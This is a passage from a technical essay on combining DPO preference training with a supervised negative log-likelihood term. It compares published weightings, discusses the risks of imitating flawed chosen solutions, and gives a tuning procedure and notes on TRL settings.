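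The DPO models make a poor baseline, however. Hong and colleagues report elsewhere that the Llama-2 model trained with DPO produced outputs they could not evaluate on AlpacaEval, and that the Phi-2 one won only 0.78 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 6.35 per cent for ORPO. A model that often fails to follow the prompt can give varied replies just because its failures vary. Both training routes also include supervision on the chosen replies, so the comparison doesn't measure how a supervised term affects variety. Similarity between chat replies may also be a poor guide to variety in mathematics, where two solutions can share most of their wording and still use different methods.

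### Learning from flawed chosen answers

An answer key checks only the final answer. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a solution could claim that half of 48 is 22 and that 48 plus 22 is 72. Both statements are wrong, but the final answer is right, so the solution would count as correct. The NLL term would then train the model to repeat both mistakes.

Plain DPO also raises the likelihood of flawed chosen answers, but the NLL term reinforces mistakes in shared openings as well. If the chosen and rejected solutions open with the same false step, DPO's upward and downward pushes on that step cancel. In general, the net push on a shared opening is u − d, the upward weight minus the downward one. For length-normalised DPO+NLL this equals α / n, or 0.01 for a 100-token solution with α = 1, and it doesn't shrink as the margin grows.

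The same arithmetic also makes the term useful, because the term reinforces correct shared steps too. Most opening steps in a solution with the right final answer are probably correct, at least when the answer is hard to guess. The harm from the term therefore depends on how many chosen solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

Reaching the right answer by luck is rare when the answer is a specific number and much more common in multiple-choice tests such as ARC. Suppose the model that Pang and colleagues trained either knows an answer or guesses among four options. Its starting accuracy of 77.8 per cent would then mean that it knew about 70 per cent of the answers and guessed another 7 per cent correctly, so about one in ten of its correct solutions would be lucky guesses.

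Lucky guesses probably make up a higher share of the *chosen* solutions, because a question yields pairs only if the model also gets it wrong at least once. The first ARC round had about 20,000 pairs at 20 per question, so only about 1,000 of the 7,700 training questions supplied any. This excluded questions the model reliably answered correctly and left those where it was unsure. If the model never made mistakes on questions it knew, every chosen solution would be a lucky guess. Real models also make mistakes on questions they mostly understand, so the true share must lie somewhere in between.

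Pang and colleagues consider their method robust to the noise from lucky guesses because accuracy on ARC still improved. But they did not compare training on sound solutions with training on flawed ones, so the improvement shows only that the noise didn't cancel the benefit. It also doesn't show whether the model's reasoning improved. A model can score well on a multiple-choice test while giving explanations that don't support its choices, and the NLL term would make those explanations more likely whenever the answer was correct.

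With off-policy data, the model may also pick up the habits of whoever wrote the chosen answers. Hong and colleagues give some indication of how much the quality of those answers matters when supervision dominates the loss. They trained Mistral-7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback and on a cleaned version of similar size, with the same settings. Cleaning the data raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval from 87.9 to 91.4 per cent, about two standard errors. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 11.3 to 12.2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. The share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction under the strict criterion rose from 50.1 to 52.9 per cent.

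Better data would probably have helped DPO too, but Hong and colleagues did not run DPO on both versions of the data. To measure the added risk from the supervised term, an experimenter could have a grader check every step of the chosen solutions, then train DPO and DPO+NLL once each on sound solutions and once each on an equal number that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the term makes the model more vulnerable to flawed solutions, DPO+NLL should lose more accuracy than DPO when the faulty set replaces the sound one. The experimenter should also grade the reasoning in the test solutions, because checking only the final answers could miss a decline in reasoning.

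Developers can reduce the risk without knowing its exact size. They can turn multiple-choice questions into open ones, which makes lucky guesses rare, or use a reward model to choose among the correct solutions, as Dokmeci and colleagues did. Reward models also make mistakes, though, and if one always gives the highest scores to the same kind of solution, the chosen solutions will become less varied.

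## How large should the supervised term be, and who uses it?

Published values of alpha, the weight of the NLL term, range from 0.00001 to 1. Much of this spread comes from different values of beta and from whether developers sum or average the log-likelihood over tokens. No single value suits every model, so a developer has to choose one by testing on held-out problems.

### Recipes with and without the term

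*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added an NLL term to DPO when training its large open Llama 3 models, with alpha at 0.2 and beta at 0.1. The developers wanted to stabilise training, preserve the format of the answers and stop the chosen answers from losing likelihood. They took the idea from Pang and colleagues but gave the term a fifth of the weight that Pang's team had used.

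Nvidia's developers give similar reasons in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Under plain DPO, they saw the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected answers fall steadily, even when the chosen answers were good. Long training also overfitted the model, and gains on one test usually came with losses on another. They added a supervised loss on the chosen answers to keep the model close to the preference data, which other models had written. They searched weights for this loss from 0.00001 to 0.001 and values of beta from 0.0003 to 0.003.

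The Nemotron model solved 87.9 per cent of GSM8K problems before this DPO stage and 88.5 per cent after it, a difference well within sampling error. So preference training did not visibly reduce its mathematical accuracy, but without a run that omits the supervised term, we can't tell whether the term was the reason. The preference data also included GSM8K and MATH training problems with checked answers, which could have protected accuracy by themselves.

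Three more rounds with another loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), raised GSM8K accuracy to 92.3 per cent. This loss trains the margin to match the difference between the two answers' reward-model scores, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin. The developers kept the supervised term but set its weight to 0.00001, the bottom of the earlier range. Their RPO is a different method from the "Iterative RPO" of Pang and colleagues.

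*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) applies DPO+NLL to a model that judges other models' answers. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of written critiques with verdicts. They tried only two alphas, 0.5 and 1, and used 1, so a larger value might have worked better still.

Other developers appear to leave the term out. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes DPO with beta at 0.5 and log-probabilities summed over the whole answer. Its description of the training set-up gives no weight for a supervised loss. A high beta is another way to limit drift. These four documents are too few to show how common the term is.

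### Putting the weights on one scale

We can compare these recipes by asking how much the NLL term adds to DPO's upward push on the chosen answer in the first training step. From the weights derived earlier, the relative increase for an answer of n tokens is

increase = 2α / (β × n) if averaged

increase = 2α / β if summed

The table applies this to a 100-token answer.

| Recipe | Alpha | Beta | NLL over tokens | Increase in upward push |
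|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | averaged | 20% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.2 | 0.1 | averaged, if it follows Pang and colleagues | 4% |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues | 0.03 | apparently 0.01 | printed as a sum, probably averaged | 6% |
| Leng and colleagues, Qwen3 runs | 1 | 5 | averaged, as is the preference part | 40% |
| *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* | 0.005 × beta | any | summed | 1% |
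| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, DPO stage | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | unclear | 0.007% to 7% if averaged, 0.7% to 670% if summed |

On this scale, Nemotron's weights are less extreme than they look, because its betas were also very small. An alpha of 0.001 with a beta of 0.0003 gives a slightly larger increase than Llama 3's alpha of 0.2 with a beta of 0.1, if both average the supervised term over tokens. If Nemotron's developers summed it over tokens instead, the early steps at that setting would be mostly supervised training.

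Averaging only the NLL part weakens the term on long solutions, which matters for models that write long chains of reasoning. With Pang and colleagues' settings, the increase is only 0.4 per cent for a 5,000-token solution, and restoring it to 20 per cent would require an alpha of 50.

An alpha of 50 would probably be too large for long solutions, because the preference part also fades sooner on them. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1, the two parts are equally strong on a 5,000-token solution once the margin reaches about 6.2. To reach this balance, the gap in log-likelihood has to widen by only 0.012 per token, compared with 0.22 per token for a 100-token solution. A suitable alpha for long solutions may therefore lie well above 1 and well below 50, and the developer has to search for it.

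ORPO's lambda weights the preference part of the loss, so ORPO needs a separate comparison. Hong and colleagues used a lambda of 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral, with likelihoods averaged over tokens. For the worked pair from the earlier sections, the upward push is initially about 3.9, 4.6 and 8.1 times the downward one at these values. The ratio is 1.2 for DPO+NLL in Pang and colleagues' recipe, so ORPO at these settings is much closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

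### A printed sum that is probably an average

Yuan, Yu and colleagues tried alpha values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and found 0.03 best on AlpacaEval 2.0. They write the supervised loss as −log p(y_c | x), which is a sum over all tokens. But they say that at an alpha of 0.5 the supervised part was about as large as the DPO part when training began, which doesn't fit a sum.

The code almost certainly averaged the supervised loss over tokens rather than summing it. The DPO loss always starts at 0.693, so half of the supervised loss can match it only if the supervised loss is about 1.39. As an average per token, 1.39 corresponds to a typical token probability of 25 per cent, which is plausible for a chat reply that another model wrote. As a sum, it would mean that the model had a 25 per cent chance of producing the entire reply word for word, which is implausible. Even for the worked 100-token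 solution, with a log-likelihood of −40, half of the summed loss would be 20, or 29 times the DPO loss.

The group stopped the search at 0.5 so that the supervised loss would not dominate training. But two losses of equal size can push on the model with very different strength. With beta at 0.01 and alpha at 0.5, the averaged NLL term at the start pushes as hard as DPO on a 100-token reply, but only a third as hard on a 300-token one. With beta at 0.1, it pushes only a tenth and a thirtieth as hard, respectively. The relative size of the losses is therefore a poor reason to rule out higher alphas, although the best value in this search was well below 0.5.

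### Why mathematics and chat may need different weights

Each group chose its weight for a different purpose. Pang and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round on GSM8K, then used 1 on all three of their tasks. They don't report accuracy at the other three values, so a developer can't tell whether 0.5 or 2 would have done nearly as well. Yuan, Yu and colleagues chose 0.03 based only on chat win rate, so their result doesn't show which weight would protect accuracy on mathematics.

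Verified solutions justify a higher weight than chat replies because they are more often worth imitating. When there was no answer key, Nvidia's developers used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen answers. In the later stage, they filtered less strictly and gave the supervised term a smaller weight. They don't connect the two decisions, but it makes sense to imitate the chosen answers less when they are worse.

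Checking final answers against a key doesn't catch faulty steps, so the Llama 3 developers also trained reward models to detect wrong intermediate steps and removed solutions containing them from the training data. With a filter like this, a developer can raise alpha with less risk of teaching bad reasoning.

In the table, the two recipes for checked mathematical solutions have increases of 20 and 40 per cent, and the one for chat preferences has an increase of 6 per cent. This fits the argument, but three recipes that also differ in model and beta can't confirm it. A developer with mixed data could set one alpha for checked solutions and a lower one for chat replies, then compare this with a single alpha for both.

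### Choosing a weight

The following procedure starts from plain DPO, because a supervised term can hide a badly chosen learning rate.

1. Set aside problems for choosing the settings, and a separate test set for the final model. Tune the learning rate, beta and number of passes with alpha at 0.
2. Print both parts of the loss before the first update. The DPO part should be 0.693. If the supervised part before weighting is around 1 or less, the code probably averages over tokens, and if it is in the tens or hundreds, the code sums.
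3. Choose three alphas that give clearly different increases at the typical solution length. With beta at 0.1, 400-token solutions and an averaged term, alphas of 1, 4 and 16 give increases of 5, 20 and 80 per cent.
4. Train with each alpha and test several checkpoints, including the last one. Test the alpha-0 model at the same points.
5. If two settings are equally accurate within sampling error, use the smaller alpha, which costs less elsewhere.

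The fifth step is important because scores on small held-out sets are noisy. Pang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out problems, and at 73 per cent accuracy, a score on that many problems has a standard error of 1.4 points. If four alphas were equally good, the best of the four scores could be about 1.5 points above their average by chance.

During each run, the developer should log the log-likelihood of the chosen and rejected answers on training pairs and held-out pairs. The developer should also measure drift separately, for example by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging log p − log p_ref over them, which estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. The developer should choose between settings by accuracy on held-out mathematics, and use the other measurements to help explain that accuracy.

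| Chosen likelihood | Rejected likelihood | Held-out accuracy | Likely explanation and next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls faster | Falls | Displacement or too large a learning rate. Raise alpha in one run and lower the learning rate in another. |
| Falls | Falls faster | Rises | The displacement is harmless so far. Keep alpha low and watch later checkpoints. |
| Rises | Rises about as much | Flat | Supervision outweighs the preference. Lower alpha. |
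| Rises | Falls | Rises | The balance suits the data. Keep the setting. |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The model may be imitating flawed solutions or drifting. Inspect the chosen answers and lower alpha. |
| Rises on training pairs only | Any | Falls | The model is memorising. Train for fewer passes. |

These explanations follow from the mechanisms and experiments in earlier sections, but each pattern can have more than one cause, so the next run should change only one setting. High drift with steady accuracy on mathematics is a reason to test chat and other skills before raising alpha further.

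### Setting the term in TRL

Developers who use TRL can add the term without writing a new loss. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify, TRL's DPO trainer can combine several losses, each with its own weight. Combining `"sigmoid"`, the standard DPO loss, with `"sft"`, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer, gives DPO+NLL. If the developer sets no weights, both losses count equally, which is equivalent to an alpha of 1.

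The documentation also gives a recipe for Mixed Preference Optimization, the method from the earlier experiment on reasoning about images. It assigns a weight of 0.8 to the DPO loss, 0.2 to a classifier loss that separates chosen from rejected answers, and 1 to the supervised loss. If the classifier uses a standard logistic loss on the implicit rewards, the two preference losses together have the same initial gradient as plain DPO, so training would begin as it does in DPO+NLL with an alpha of 1.

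Three defaults and labels in TRL could mislead someone training on mathematics:

- The trainer cuts off sequences longer than 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and keeps the beginning. A long solution would lose its final answer, and the NLL term would then reward an unfinished derivation. The LLM-jp-4 developers avoided this by dropping pairs in which either sequence exceeded 64,000 tokens.
- The logged value `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. It can rise while the model solves fewer problems.
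- The logged value `rewards/chosen` includes beta. With beta at 0.1, a value of −0.5 means that the chosen answers have lost 5 units of log-likelihood on average.

The documentation also suggests fine-tuning on the chosen answers first and then running DPO. Pang and colleagues got poor results on mathematics with that sequence, so a developer should at least compare it with a run that keeps the supervised loss during DPO.

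### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Much training in mathematics now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers and each update favours the correct ones. In a simple version, a correct solution gets a weight of one minus the model's success rate on that problem, and a wrong solution gets minus the success rate. If the model solves a problem in eight of ten attempts, each correct solution has a weight of 0.2, and adding a supervised term on correct solutions with a weight of 0.1 raises it to 0.3. If the model succeeds once in ten attempts, the same term raises the weight from 0.9 to 1.0. When every attempt succeeds, the ordinary weights are all zero and only the supervised term trains the model. The term would therefore add most, in relative terms, on problems the model already solves, so developers can't simply reuse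 an alpha from DPO.
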